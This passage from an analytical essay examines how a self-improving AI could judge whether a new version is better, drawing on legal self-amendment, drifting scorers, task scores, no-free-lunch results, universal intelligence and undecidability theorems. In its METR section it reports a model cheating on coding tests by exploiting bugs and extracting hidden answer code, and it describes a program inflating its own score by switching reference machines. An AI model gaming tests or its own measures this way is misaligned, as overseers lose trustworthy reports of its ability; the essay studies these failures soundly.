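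Yudkowsky answers that human minds did not arise at random, and that natural selection would have removed brains with such rules. This is a fair reply for people, but it doesn't help a machine with a scorer that a programmer has just written. It also relies on biology that we accept because of our ordinary reasoning, as he would admit. He is probably right that no one can do better, but the lack of an alternative doesn't show that the method works.

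### Constitutions that amend themselves

Constitutions offer real cases in which a rule for making changes has changed itself. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued in 1969 that this is logically impossible. Suber, in *Self-Application*, sets out the argument in steps. Suppose that clause AC1 makes an amendment valid if and only if three quarters of the states ratify it. A proposed replacement, AC2, makes an amendment valid if and only if two thirds of voters approve it. The states then reason as follows:

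1. By AC1, if three quarters of the states ratify AC2, it becomes valid law.
2. Three quarters of the states have ratified AC2.
3. Therefore, AC2 is valid law.

Under AC1, an amendment is valid only if the states ratify it, while AC2 requires a popular vote instead. The conclusion therefore contradicts AC1, the rule used in the first step, and no valid argument from consistent premises can contradict one of them.

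An obvious reply, made in *Modelling Fundamental Legal Change* (2015), is that the two clauses are never in force at the same time. The paper traces the puzzle to a form of logic that cannot represent time. Suber thinks that such replies fail, because AC2 gets its authority from AC1 and so has to follow from it. For a program, however, the reply seems to be enough. The instruction "x = x + 1" would be absurd as an equation, but it works in a program because the x on the right is the old value and the x on the left is the new one. An old acceptance rule can install a different one in the same way.

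Ross knew that amendment clauses do change, so he proposed an unwritten rule above the constitution. Under this rule, people must obey the authority that the amendment clause sets up until that authority names a successor, then obey the successor, and so on. Nobody can amend this rule. Suber, in *Paradox of Self-Amendment*, calls the proposal "comical and unscientific". He argues that wanting to avoid contradiction may be a good reason to make a law, but is not evidence that the law already exists. Ross also had no reason except convenience to stop at one unwritten level.

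Even if Ross's rule exists, it isn't a standard. A state could use its amendment clause to give one person all power over amendments, and Ross's rule would require everyone to obey that person. Like the function f in Ashby's argument, the rule stays the same through every change because it is compatible with all of them.

Suber's own answer starts with the fact that, when he wrote, 47 American states had amended their own amendment clauses. No court had struck down any of these changes, and none had ruled directly on whether they were constitutional, because nobody had challenged their constitutionality. Following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, Suber holds that a law gets its authority from the people who accept it and the officials who apply it. Two people who have signed a contract that forbids revocation can still agree to tear it up, since their agreement gave the contract its force.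 If acceptance makes AC2 valid, AC2 doesn't have to follow logically from the clause it replaces.

This shows that a system can change its own top level and keep working, but not that the change is good. Suber notes that Hart meant acceptance to explain legality, not legitimacy. Acceptance also comes from people, who can read both clauses and think about where each would lead. The puzzle program has nothing comparable. If "acceptance" means only that the program keeps running the new rule, every rule it installs will count as accepted.

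### Three scorers that check one another

Suppose the puzzle program has three scorers, and each marks every answer right or wrong. Scorer P puts the answer back into the puzzle to see whether it fits, Q solves the puzzle by a different method and compares the results, and R checks the working for gaps. Each is wrong about 10 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

Each scorer will then differ from both of the others on about nine answers in 100. If a bad revision makes R wrong 40 per cent of the time, R will differ from both of the others on about 33 answers in 100, while P and Q will each still do so on about nine. The program can therefore detect that R has become worse without a list of correct answers and without assuming in advance that any one scorer is reliable. If P fails later, the program can detect that in the same way by comparing P with Q and R.

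But the result depends on the scorers making different mistakes. If the modifier rewrites Q using code from R, both may be wrong about the same 40 answers in 100. Q and R will then always agree with each other, and P, which is still right 90 per cent of the time, will disagree with them on about 42 answers in 100. The program will therefore revise P, even though P is its only good scorer.

Gradual changes can have the same effect without any copying. Suppose each scorer gives a version one point for each solved puzzle and w points for each failed attempt, and w starts at zero in all three. The scorers change one at a time, in turn. The program accepts a new w if it is within 0.02 of the average of the other two, and the modifier always proposes the highest w that will pass, because this raises the scores. The first three changes set w to 0.02, 0.03 and 0.045, and after that each new w is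 about 0.013 higher than the last.

The three values are never more than 0.03 apart, so the scorers always nearly agree. Version B, with 70 solutions and 10 failures, scores 70 + 10w. Version C, with 50 solutions and 45 failures, scores 50 + 45w. C overtakes B once w passes 4/7, or about 0.57, and after 45 turns all three scorers rank C first. No step here looks like a change of goal, unlike the single step in which the hedonistic agent adopted an easy goal.

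### Can a set of standards agree and still be bad?

Moritz Schlick, another member of Neurath's circle in Vienna, made the general objection in *The Foundation of Knowledge* (1934) that if agreement among statements were enough for truth, a consistent fairy tale would be as true as a chemistry textbook. Also, when statements conflict, one can restore agreement by dropping different ones, so agreement alone doesn't determine which to keep.

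This objection does not apply to the metal plates, because it is a theorem of geometry that only flat surfaces fit together in all three pairs. No similar theorem guarantees that scorers who agree are good scorers. Defenders of mutual revision therefore need something besides agreement to show that the scorers are good, and it may turn out to be something that cannot itself be revised.

#### Small changes

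One proposal is to allow only small changes. Bukatin (2024), in *Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems*, suggests running new components slowly at first, or adding them to only a few copies of a system, so that the rest has time to react if something goes wrong. This should work well against sudden failures but much less well against drift, because every change in w was already small. If the program had allowed a margin of only 0.01, all three scorers would still have ranked C first after 88 turns.

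Bukatin also suggests that some copies from older generations should keep running unchanged. The original scorer, with w at zero, would still rank B above C by 70 to 50, and comparing its scores with the current ones would show how far the other scorers had moved. If the current scorers can overrule the old one, they probably will, since all three contradict its ranking. If they can't, the old scorer becomes a permanent judge, and the program again relies on a fixed given. Engineers could instead treat the difference as a warning and investigate it themselves, but they would then be providing an external check.

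#### Observations

Observations that the machine doesn't control can also end a false agreement. If customers return every wrong answer, they will return 10 per round from version B and 45 from version C, regardless of what the scorers count.

The program still has to treat returned answers as a sign that something is wrong. Neurath allowed scientists to discard an observation that conflicts with everything else they accept, and a program with three scorers that reward attempts could likewise dismiss the returns as customers' mistakes. Yudkowsky points out that religious people who lose their faith often do so because of something they notice while they still believe, such as unanswered prayers. Unanswered prayers can weaken their faith because they expected answers. A standard can fail in this way only if it implies a prediction. Returned answers can therefore count against "this score measures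 what customers want", which predicts that customers will keep the answers with high scores, but not against "attempts are good", which predicts nothing about customers.

So observations can correct a standard if the machine treats the standard as an estimate of something outside itself and keeps the records that count against it. These two requirements stay fixed during the correction, but they are much weaker than a fixed scorer. The program could replace all three scorers, and even its method of collecting returns, as long as it didn't do so to get rid of unfavorable evidence. This seems the most useful of the replies, although someone outside the program may have to enforce the last condition.

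#### Invariants

An invariant is a property that remains true through every change. A designer might require that 100 right answers always score more than 100 wrong ones. In the example of the drifting scorers, this holds while w is below 1, through the first 74 turns, but C overtakes B long before then. An invariant has to be strong enough to rule out the changes that matter, so the designer needs to know in advance which changes those are.

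Constitutions have long had invariants, in the form of clauses that forbid certain amendments. *A Fossilised Constitution?* (*Ratio Juris*, 2004) discusses a way around them called double amendment, in which legislators first repeal the clause that forbids a change and then make the change. To prevent this, the clause must also forbid its own amendment, as in an example from Suber's *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself*, "Neither rule R nor this sentence shall be amended". An invariant in a self-modifying program needs the same protection, which makes it a fully fixed given.

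*Modelling Fundamental Legal Change* cites the legal theorist Nikolas Roos, who finds it self-evident that any system must have a core of rules that do not change. The article replies that this is only a practical judgement by someone reluctant to see change. Roos may have good practical reasons for that reluctance, but they don't make an unchanging core logically necessary.

Bukatin proposes that the system discover and refine its invariants gradually, together with people and anyone else who has a stake in the result, rather than keep invariants that someone wrote once. The system would satisfy them only approximately. This avoids locking in an early mistake, but a property that the system can refine may drift as w did. Bukatin therefore adds that the process of choosing invariants must be fair and stay fair, because a rigged process might be as bad as none. Fairness is then the invariant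 that protects the others, but Bukatin leaves its definition to later work.

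## Whether "better" can be defined without a survival test

Machines that judge changes by their present goals, and machines whose scorers correct one another, both need some standard for what a good machine does well. Survival is one such standard, but under it a program that has deleted its solver can count as an improvement. In September 1998 Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer, asked for a different kind of standard, an objective criterion to show which of two designs was better. He was replying to Yudkowsky, who had described a machine that designs a better machine, which designs a still better one, and so on. Finney argued that the later machines must be better at something besides designing the next one, or the improvement would be meaningless.

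Finney thought that IQ tests might do at first, but that the machines would eventually become too clever for them and would have to write new tests for successors cleverer than themselves. A person could look for a machine that solves in a day the problems she solves in a week, but this only measures speed. More intelligent people can also deal with problems that others can't handle at all, and Finney asked how anyone could evaluate abilities that they don't understand.

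He also doubted that the best designers would do well on an IQ test. The "Browns," aliens in Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle's science fiction, build things extraordinarily fast but might fail at much else. The fastest way for a machine to improve itself might be to become like a Brown, but someone would have to decide whether that counted as better.

### Good modules and a good whole

Yudkowsky answered the next day that the machine would redesign itself one module at a time, so it wouldn't have to rate whole minds. Modules have plain measures, such as speed, search depth and performance on small test problems. For a new chess module, the test could be whether it beats Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. The measure of the whole machine would be how well it redesigned modules. Yudkowsky denied that this was circular, because everything would ultimately rest on the plain measures.

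A module can improve by its own measure and make the whole machine worse. Suppose the puzzle program's solver consists of a searcher, which suggests answers, and a checker, which can examine 100 suggestions a minute and passes only the right ones. The present searcher makes 50 suggestions a minute, each for a different puzzle, and 10 per cent of them are right, so the program solves five puzzles a minute. A new searcher makes 200 suggestions a minute, and 4 per cent are right. Tested by itself, the new searcher is better, because it makes eight right suggestions a minute instead of five. But the checker can examine only half of the 200 suggestions, so the program now solves four puzzles a minute.

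A faster checker would raise the figure to eight, so the new searcher may still be a useful step. But nobody can tell this without measuring the whole program. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes Omohundro's suggestion that a self-improving system will move resources from parts where they add little to parts where they add more. These gains are in the performance of the whole system, so the machine needs a measure of that performance before it can balance its parts.

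Skill at redesigning modules can't be this measure. A machine that produced the new searcher has shown such skill, since the new searcher beats the old one on the searcher's own test, yet the program solves fewer puzzles. We can still judge the puzzle program by counting solved puzzles, but nobody has an equally simple count for a machine that is supposed to be generally intelligent. Yudkowsky added that a machine in a dead end can always retrace its steps, but it can do so only if it has kept its old versions and notices that it is in a dead end.

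He also answered Finney's worry about judging a superior intelligence by saying that it would judge itself, just as Einstein didn't ask college dropouts to assess his abilities. But astronomers who could never have invented general relativity tested it in 1919 by measuring how much the Sun bent starlight during an eclipse. Their measurements were better evidence for the theory than Einstein's opinion of himself would have been, although they tested only one prediction, not his overall intelligence.

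### Task scores

"Better" can be defined without a survival test, for example as solving more puzzles. The important questions are how much each definition assumes and whether it still works for a machine with many abilities.

Yampolskiy summarises Matt Mahoney's formal version of the task score. A goal is a function G that assigns a number to each output, and one program can improve on another only with respect to a goal they share. A program is recursively self-improving if it outputs a second program, which outputs a third, and so on without end, each improving on the one before with respect to the same G. The goal is therefore given in advance and does not change. If one version counted solutions and the next counted attempts, then under Mahoney's definition the second would not be an improvement on the first, however well it did.

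Even with a fixed goal, small improvements are hard to detect. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, reports a chess programmer's estimate that it takes more than 10,000 games, or about a day on a home computer, to confirm that a new version is 1 per cent better. His example is 5,050 wins against 4,950, but that is too few games for much confidence, because two equally good programs would produce a result at least that lopsided in the new version's favour about 16 per cent of the time. With 40,000 games and the same win rate, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. Halving the advantage quadruples the number of games needed, so a machine whose improvements keep shrinking has to spend more and more of its time on tests.

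An average score also hides how a machine succeeds and fails. Turchin compares an AI that completes ten out of ten tasks of complexity 100 with one that completes nine tasks of complexity 110 and fails badly on the tenth. Their averages are almost the same, at 100 and 99, but the steadier AI would be better for driving a car and the other for scientific research.

#### One model with three scores

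A task score depends on how attempts are marked as well as on the tasks. In an evaluation published in June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The horizon isn't how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

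Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. On one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
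|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

The same attempts can give such different results because the horizon depends on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours. It succeeds honestly in six, cheats in eight and fails in six. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 30 per cent of the time, so its horizon is less than 16 hours. If the tester discards the eight attempts with cheating, it succeeds in six out of 12, so its horizon is 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, it succeeds 70 per cent of the time, so its horizon is more than 16 hours.

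Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieves within the rules, but it may underrate the model's ability, since Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the attempts avoids assuming that Sol would have failed without cheating, but it left METR without data for several of its most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes measures the ability to pass the tests by any means, which matters to anyone worried about what a model could do. METR doesn't regard any of the figures as robust. It relied on other benchmarks and the general trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models.

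The choice can also affect how models rank. Under METR's usual rule, Transformer puts Sol about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. Because Sol cheated unusually often, a rule that rewarded cheating would probably help it more than the others. A machine that used the time horizon to choose its own successors would also need a rule for cheating. Under the lenient rule, it would keep versions that were better at finding the answers in the test files. METR defines cheating by what the task setters meant to allow, which can't be determined from the test results alone.

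### Breadth of ability

Finney's Browns would get excellent scores on engineering tasks, which may be a reason to define "better" as being good at many things. That definition requires someone to decide how much each thing counts. Suppose version F scores 60 at chess and 40 at poker, and version G scores 50 and 55. With equal weights, G has the higher average, 52.5 to 50. If chess counts twice as much as poker, F has the higher average, about 53.3 to 51.7.

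Yampolskiy concludes from such cases that no change is strictly an improvement, because a gain in one area always comes with a loss in another. This is too strong, since he also says that efficiency can be measured when the old and new programs do the same thing. A version that gives all the same answers in half the time with the same memory is better on any sensible weighting. The problem remains for changes that help in some areas and hurt in others, which are probably most of the interesting ones.

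#### The no-free-lunch theorem

A theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997 shows that all searchers are equal if every possible task gets the same weight, which may seem the fairest choice. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) states the theorem for "black-box" search, in which a searcher can learn about a function only by trying inputs and seeing the outputs. Averaged over all possible functions on a given set of inputs, any two searchers that never repeat an input perform equally well by any measure based on the outputs they find.

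The simplest example has two inputs, 0 and 1, and two possible outputs, also 0 and 1. An output of 1 is a success. Searcher L tries input 0 first, and searcher R tries input 1 first. There are only four possible functions:

| Function | Output for input 0 (L's first result) | Output for input 1 (R's first result) |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same as the input | 0 | 1 |
| Opposite of the input | 1 | 0 |
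| Always 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each searcher succeeds on its first try with two of the four functions. After the second try, each has seen both outputs, so neither can be ahead.

Learning from earlier results doesn't help either. With three inputs there are eight possible functions. If the first two tries both give 1, two functions remain possible, one with a 1 for the last input and one with a 0. The same two values remain possible for the last input after any other pair of results. Earlier results therefore give a searcher no information about inputs it hasn't tried.

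In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) applies the same reasoning to cross-validation, which means choosing between learning programs by testing them on examples they did not train on. "Anti-cross-validation" means choosing the program that does worst on this test. Over all possible functions, it beats cross-validation as often as it loses. The puzzle program keeps the version with the higher score. This relies on a similar assumption, that a version which solved more of the old puzzles will also solve more of the new ones. Hardly anyone would doubt this, but according to Wolpert nobody has managed to state the assumption behind it formally.

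#### The reply that the world is regular

Critics of the theorem answer that real problems aren't a random draw from all possible functions. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* reports the objection that many of these functions are unnatural and would never arise in practice. If a cake is slightly underdone after 30 minutes and slightly overdone after 40, it will probably be about right after 35. A baker who uses this will do better than one who tries times at random.

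*Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, describes exactly when the theorem holds for a set of equally likely functions. The set must be closed under permutation, meaning that rearranging the outputs of any function in the set produces another function in the set. Suppose we know that the output never falls as the input rises. This rules out the function that gives the opposite of the input. Rearranging the outputs of "same as the input" would produce that excluded function, so the theorem doesn't apply. R succeeds on its first try with two of the three remaining functions, and L with only one. Igel and Toussaint think that the problems people care about are unlikely to meet the condition.

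Wolpert replies that saying the world isn't uniform doesn't tell us which searcher to use. If the output never rises with the input, L beats R by two to one instead. Both worlds are regular, so we have to know the kind of regularity to choose between the searchers.

A more general reply relies on Occam's razor. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, gave each function a weight that halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that computes it. This favours simple functions but no particular kind of regularity. Some searchers then do better than others, but the advantage is limited because some simple functions are still hard to search. If one of 100 inputs gives a 1, and each is equally likely to be that input, every searcher needs 50.5 tries on average to find it. The limits depend on constants that may be extremely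 small, so Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter warn against overstating their importance. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, showed that a preference for simplicity also gives some programs an advantage in learning to classify.

Yampolskiy lists the no-free-lunch theorem among the obstacles to recursive self-improvement, because a machine searching through all possible designs would have nothing to narrow the search. But in a world with regularities, a machine can narrow the search using its experience of which designs have worked. It can also read its own code, so it isn't confined to black-box search and may be able to work out that a change will help before trying it, as a Gödel machine does. The theorem is a good reason not to define improvement as "better at everything, with all tasks counting equally", but it gives little reason to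 think that machines can't improve.

#### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter chose weights for all the tasks that a computer could set. After comparing many psychologists' definitions, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, described intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E.

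- π is the agent, a rule that chooses each action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, when it runs on some chosen computer called the reference machine.
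- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose there are just two environments, a maze that takes three bits to describe and a card game that takes five. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Agent X expects a reward of 0.8 in the maze and 0.2 in the card game, so its score is 0.8/8 + 0.2/32 ≈ 0.106. Agent Y expects 0.4 and 1, so its score is 0.4/8 + 1/32 ≈ 0.081. X is more intelligent by this measure because it does better in the simpler environment, which has more weight.

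The formula sensibly gives Deep Blue a low score. Deep Blue would earn a high reward at chess, but chess is complex enough to have a small weight, and Deep Blue would do badly at nearly everything else. Legg and Hutter show that a very basic learning program, one that just keeps a table of the rewards that followed its actions, would score higher. Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating the score by testing the agent on a random sample of environments.

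The weights depend on the reference machine, since a description that is short in one programming language may be long in another. If the maze took five bits on another machine and the card game three, X would score 0.05 and Y about 0.138, reversing their order. A program that translates between the two machines limits how much K can change. Legg and Hutter recognised that such reversals could happen, but expected the choice between simple reference machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents.

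Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score. They considered AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given reference machine, and an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever, while any other first action leads to the highest reward forever. A different reference machine can give this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight. On that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. Any agent that a computer can run, including one that does nothing, also scores almost as high as possible on some reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that this measure of intelligence is "entirely subjective".

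They admit that such reference machines are unnatural. But when Markus Müller tried to define the natural ones by how short a program each needs to simulate the others, he failed because the calculation has no stable result. One could require a reference machine to have a short translation into some trusted machine, but then one has to choose the trusted machine.

"Entirely subjective" is accurate for what can be proved about all reference machines, but it probably exaggerates the problem for people comparing real programs. Legg and Hutter found that the order of their simple agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of reference machine. The problem is more serious if the machine can change its own standard. Suppose agent Y measures its intelligence with its own interpreter as the reference machine. It can raise its score from 0.081 to 0.138 without getting better at anything, by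 switching to an interpreter in which the card game has a shorter description. To prevent this, someone has to keep the reference machine fixed.

A machine that judges changes by its present goals may have no reason to broaden its abilities. Turchin points out that an AI whose goal is to make paper clips would have no use for the ability to write verse. It would value general intelligence only so far as it led to more paper clips, and would weight each environment accordingly.

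### Skill at making successors

Because recursive self-improvement depends on each version's ability to produce the next, one might define a good version as one that produces good versions. Let q(n) be the quality of version n. If quality consists only in the quality of the successor, then

q(n) = q(n+1).

This equation is true whether every version has a quality of 0 or every version has a quality of 100. As a test, it starts the regress that Wallace thought fatal to self-improvement, because each version's quality depends on that of the next. Yudkowsky had noticed this too. In his reply to Finney, he quoted his earlier remark that trying to measure efficiency at self-enhancement "leads to circular logic". His solution was to use a separate problem to evaluate efficiency.

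A task score provides one. Let t(n) be the number of puzzles out of 100 that version n solves, and count each later generation half as much as the one before:

q(n) = t(n) + ½ q(n+1).

If a version solves 60 puzzles, its successor solves 70 and each later version solves 90, its quality is 60 + 35 + 22.5 + 11.25 + … = 140. If another version and all its successors solve 65 each, its quality is 130. The first version is better, even though it solves fewer puzzles now, because its descendants solve more. A tester who doesn't need more precision can stop after ten generations, because all the later ones together would add less than 0.2 to the total.

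The puzzles and the rate at which later generations count for less are taken as given. If each generation counted a tenth as much as the one before, the first version would have a quality of 68 and the other about 72, which would reverse their order. A tester who cares only about the distant future would need many more generations to tell the two versions apart.

Building ten generations may take too long, so testers use proxy tasks. They might give each version an hour to improve a copy of the same older solver, then count how many more puzzles that copy can solve. Researchers have also measured an agent's "clade metaproductivity", which is based on how well its descendants do on tasks.

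A proxy is useful only if it correlates with the ability testers care about. The philosopher David Chalmers called one way this could fail the correlation obstacle, which Yampolskiy describes as the possibility that none of the properties we want to increase correspond to the ability to design better software. The Browns are an extreme case. They would excel at improving old solvers, but selecting for this skill might not produce machines that were good at anything else. Testers can check for this by building a few full generations and comparing the results with what the proxy predicted, though a proxy that worked for early versions may not work for later ones.

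The same method partly answers Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher whom Yampolskiy cites, who pointed out that changes to the top-level structures of a self-improving machine are hard to assess because no higher module judges those structures. But the top level chooses between versions, so one can judge it by the versions it chooses. For example, two copies of the puzzle program could run for ten rounds, one with the rule "keep the version with the higher score" and the other with "keep any version that scores at least 50". If the first ends with a solver that solves 90 puzzles and the second with one that solves 55, the first rule has done better. This comparison still relies on the count of solved puzzles, which neither copy should be able to change during the test.

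### Approval by judges

People can often recognise good work without being able to specify it. In Wallace's example of the intuitive user interface, someone can try two designs and say which is easier to use. One could therefore define the better version of a machine as the one that competent judges prefer. The judges might be people or other AI models. Under this definition, who they are, what they know and how to combine their verdicts would be fixed.

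Approval differs from quality if judges make mistakes that a machine can exploit. Suppose judges approve 90 per cent of right answers, 10 per cent of wrong answers in plain language and 60 per cent of wrong answers in confident language. Out of 100 answers, a plain version with 70 right and 30 wrong gets 63 + 3 = 66 approvals. A confident version with 50 right and 50 wrong gets 45 + 30 = 75. If approval is the definition of "better", the confident version is better, and one can't say that the judges made a mistake. Most people who use judges would rather treat approval as evidence of something else, such as whether the answers are right. They can then check some answers and replace judges who do badly.

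Finney's question about judging a superior intelligence is most pressing here. According to Yampolskiy, how a system could test for intelligence above its own level is an unsolved problem. Clear results remove part of the problem, since a beginner who doesn't understand a grandmaster's moves can still see who won the game. But Turchin points out that in art, philosophy and predictions about the distant future, it may be unclear what counts as winning, or the result may come much too late. Also, once machines solve problems that no person has solved, nobody knows how difficult those problems were, so there is no scale for rating the machines.

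Turchin suggests that a machine could compete against copies of itself, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did in training. The opponent then always has about the right level of skill, and no judge has to understand how either copy plays. But beating the previous version doesn't guarantee progress. In rock, paper, scissors, if version 1 always plays rock, version 2 paper, version 3 scissors and version 4 rock, each version beats the one before, yet version 4 is the same as version 1. The machine can detect this by keeping its old versions as opponents, because version 4 loses to version 2. It must then decide how much that loss counts against the win over version 3, and the match results alone can't settle this.

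## Whether theorems of logic forbid a machine to judge itself

A machine could have a good definition of "better" and still be unable to apply it to itself. Some writers argue that theorems of logic by Alfred Tarski, Henry Gordon Rice, Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb make this inevitable. Nobody disputes the theorems, but the arguments based on them are weaker, mostly because they apply a result about all sentences or all programs to one particular judgement.

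### Tarski's theorem on truth

Tarski proved in the 1930s that arithmetic can't define its own truth. Arithmetic here means everything one can state about whole numbers with addition, multiplication, "not", "and" and "for every number". One can give each statement a code number, much as a computer stores text, so some statements about numbers are in effect about other statements. If a formula True(n) held for exactly the codes of the true statements, one could construct a statement L such that

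L is true if and only if True(code of L) is false.

If L is true, then True holds for its code, which makes L false. If L is false, then True does not hold for its code, which makes L true. So the formula True cannot exist, and the same applies to any richer language that can describe its own sentences.

This theorem doesn't rule out accurate self-assessment, because assessing oneself doesn't require a definition of all truth. A program can check the statement "Version B solves 70 of these 100 puzzles" by running B and counting. Arithmetic can even define truth for every statement below any fixed level of complexity, and counts like this one are at the lowest level. The LessWrong proposal to measure a program's intelligence by its storage space is therefore wrong to infer from the theorem that no system can accurately assess itself from within. The proposal also depends on this kind of self-assessment,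 since its expansion unit measures the program's own growth.

Tarski's theorem also applies to an outside judge. A language richer than arithmetic can define truth for arithmetic but not for itself. The theorem also implies that no program, whether it runs inside the machine or outside it, can correctly mark every statement of arithmetic as true or false. Arithmetic can describe what any program does, so such a program would yield a formula that defines arithmetic truth within arithmetic, which the theorem rules out.

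*Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) also starts from self-reference but reaches a more careful conclusion. Perrier represents a machine by three operations: an update that changes it, a discrimination that tells its states apart, and a self-representation. Two operations commute if their order makes no difference. If an update only makes the puzzle program's solver faster without changing what it solves, the program ranks B above C before and after. If the update replaces the count of solutions with a count of attempts, the order matters, because the program puts B first if it ranks before updating and C first if it ranks afterwards.

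Perrier proves that an update that doesn't commute with the discrimination generally won't commute with any self-representation built from that discrimination, unless certain terms cancel. A machine that changes how it tells things apart will therefore usually change its picture of itself too. Perrier takes this to mean that the machine's identity over time depends on some structure that an observer chooses to treat as fixed. This concerns whether the later machine is still the same machine, but a successor can be better without being the same. On judgement, Perrier holds only that the part doing the modifying must stay unmodified "at least for the duration of change". This agrees with Koch and leaves open whether the same part must stay fixed every time.

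### Rice's theorem on what programs do

Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. "Behaviour" means which outputs the program gives for which inputs, so the theorem doesn't cover properties of the program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines.

The proof uses the halting problem. If a checker could tell whether any given program solves the puzzles, it could also be used to tell whether any given program M finishes. To test M, one would give the checker a new program that first runs M and then, if M finishes, runs a solver known to work. This new program solves the puzzles if and only if M finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary program finishes, so the checker cannot exist.

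A machine may still be able to know, in some cases, whether its successor will behave well. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply the theorem to alignment, which they treat as a property of an AI model's outputs given its inputs. No procedure can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned. But they also point out that infinitely many models can be proved aligned, because designers can build them from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. They conclude that designers should build alignment into a system's architecture instead of trying to verify it afterwards.

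This reply seems right. A designer doesn't have to judge every possible program and can reject any that is too hard to understand. In 2009 a team in Australia finished a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system with about 8,700 lines of C code, does what its specification requires. They had written the code so that they could prove this. The puzzle program is even easier to judge. If each puzzle has a limit of one minute, the scorer can find out within 100 minutes how many of the 100 puzzles any version solves, because a version that would run forever on a puzzle fails it after a minute.

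Melo and colleagues also want every model to stop after finitely many steps. This helps but isn't enough by itself. For any program M, one can write a program that, given a number n, runs M for n steps and gives a wrong answer only if M has finished by then. The new program always stops, but it is free of wrong answers only if M never finishes. Their proposal therefore depends mainly on the proofs about a model's parts.

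#### Programs that rewrite themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends Rice's theorem to self-modification. In its model, a rewriting rule turns each program into a successor whose behaviour depends only on the original program's behaviour. A program that never replies to anything counts as unsafe. If the successor of such a program is also unsafe, and at least one safe program has an unsafe successor, then no algorithm can tell for every program whether its successor has the same safety status.

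The proof uses Rice's theorem, which applies because having the same status as one's successor is a property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. The silent program has it, and the safe program with the unsafe successor does not.

Gumbau Mezquita then draws a much stronger conclusion, that no algorithm can tell whether a program *already known to be safe* will have a safe successor. This doesn't follow. A rule that replaces every program with the silent one meets all the conditions, and the theorem holds for it because one can't always tell whether the present program is safe. But once we know that the present program is safe, we also know that its successor won't be. The same is true of the article's own example, in which a program is safe if it replies to every input, and the rewriting rule deletes every reply except the one to input 0, so no successor is ever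 safe.

The article also claims that one can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. A program that finds prime factors is a counterexample. It counts as safe if it replies to every whole number above 1 and never gives a wrong factor, though it may reply "don't know". The first version replies "don't know" to everything. Each successor searches for the smallest number to which its predecessor replied "don't know", replies to that number with a prime factor, and otherwise replies as its predecessor did. Every version behaves differently from the one before, and it is easy to prove that all of them are safe. This rule for making successors still meets the article's conditions, because it would give an unsafe successor to a program that already factorised every number. That successor would search forever for a "don't know" and never reply.

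Some rewriting rules do make a successor's safety unpredictable, which is a good reason not to use them. Suppose a program is "safe" if it replies to input 0, and each successor replies to that input only after running its predecessor on input 1 to the end. Knowing that the predecessor replies to 0 doesn't tell us whether it ever finishes on 1, so predicting the successor's safety would require solving the halting problem. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem doesn't apply if the designer restricts the machine to a small set of permitted changes, though the machine would then lose some capacity for self-improvement.

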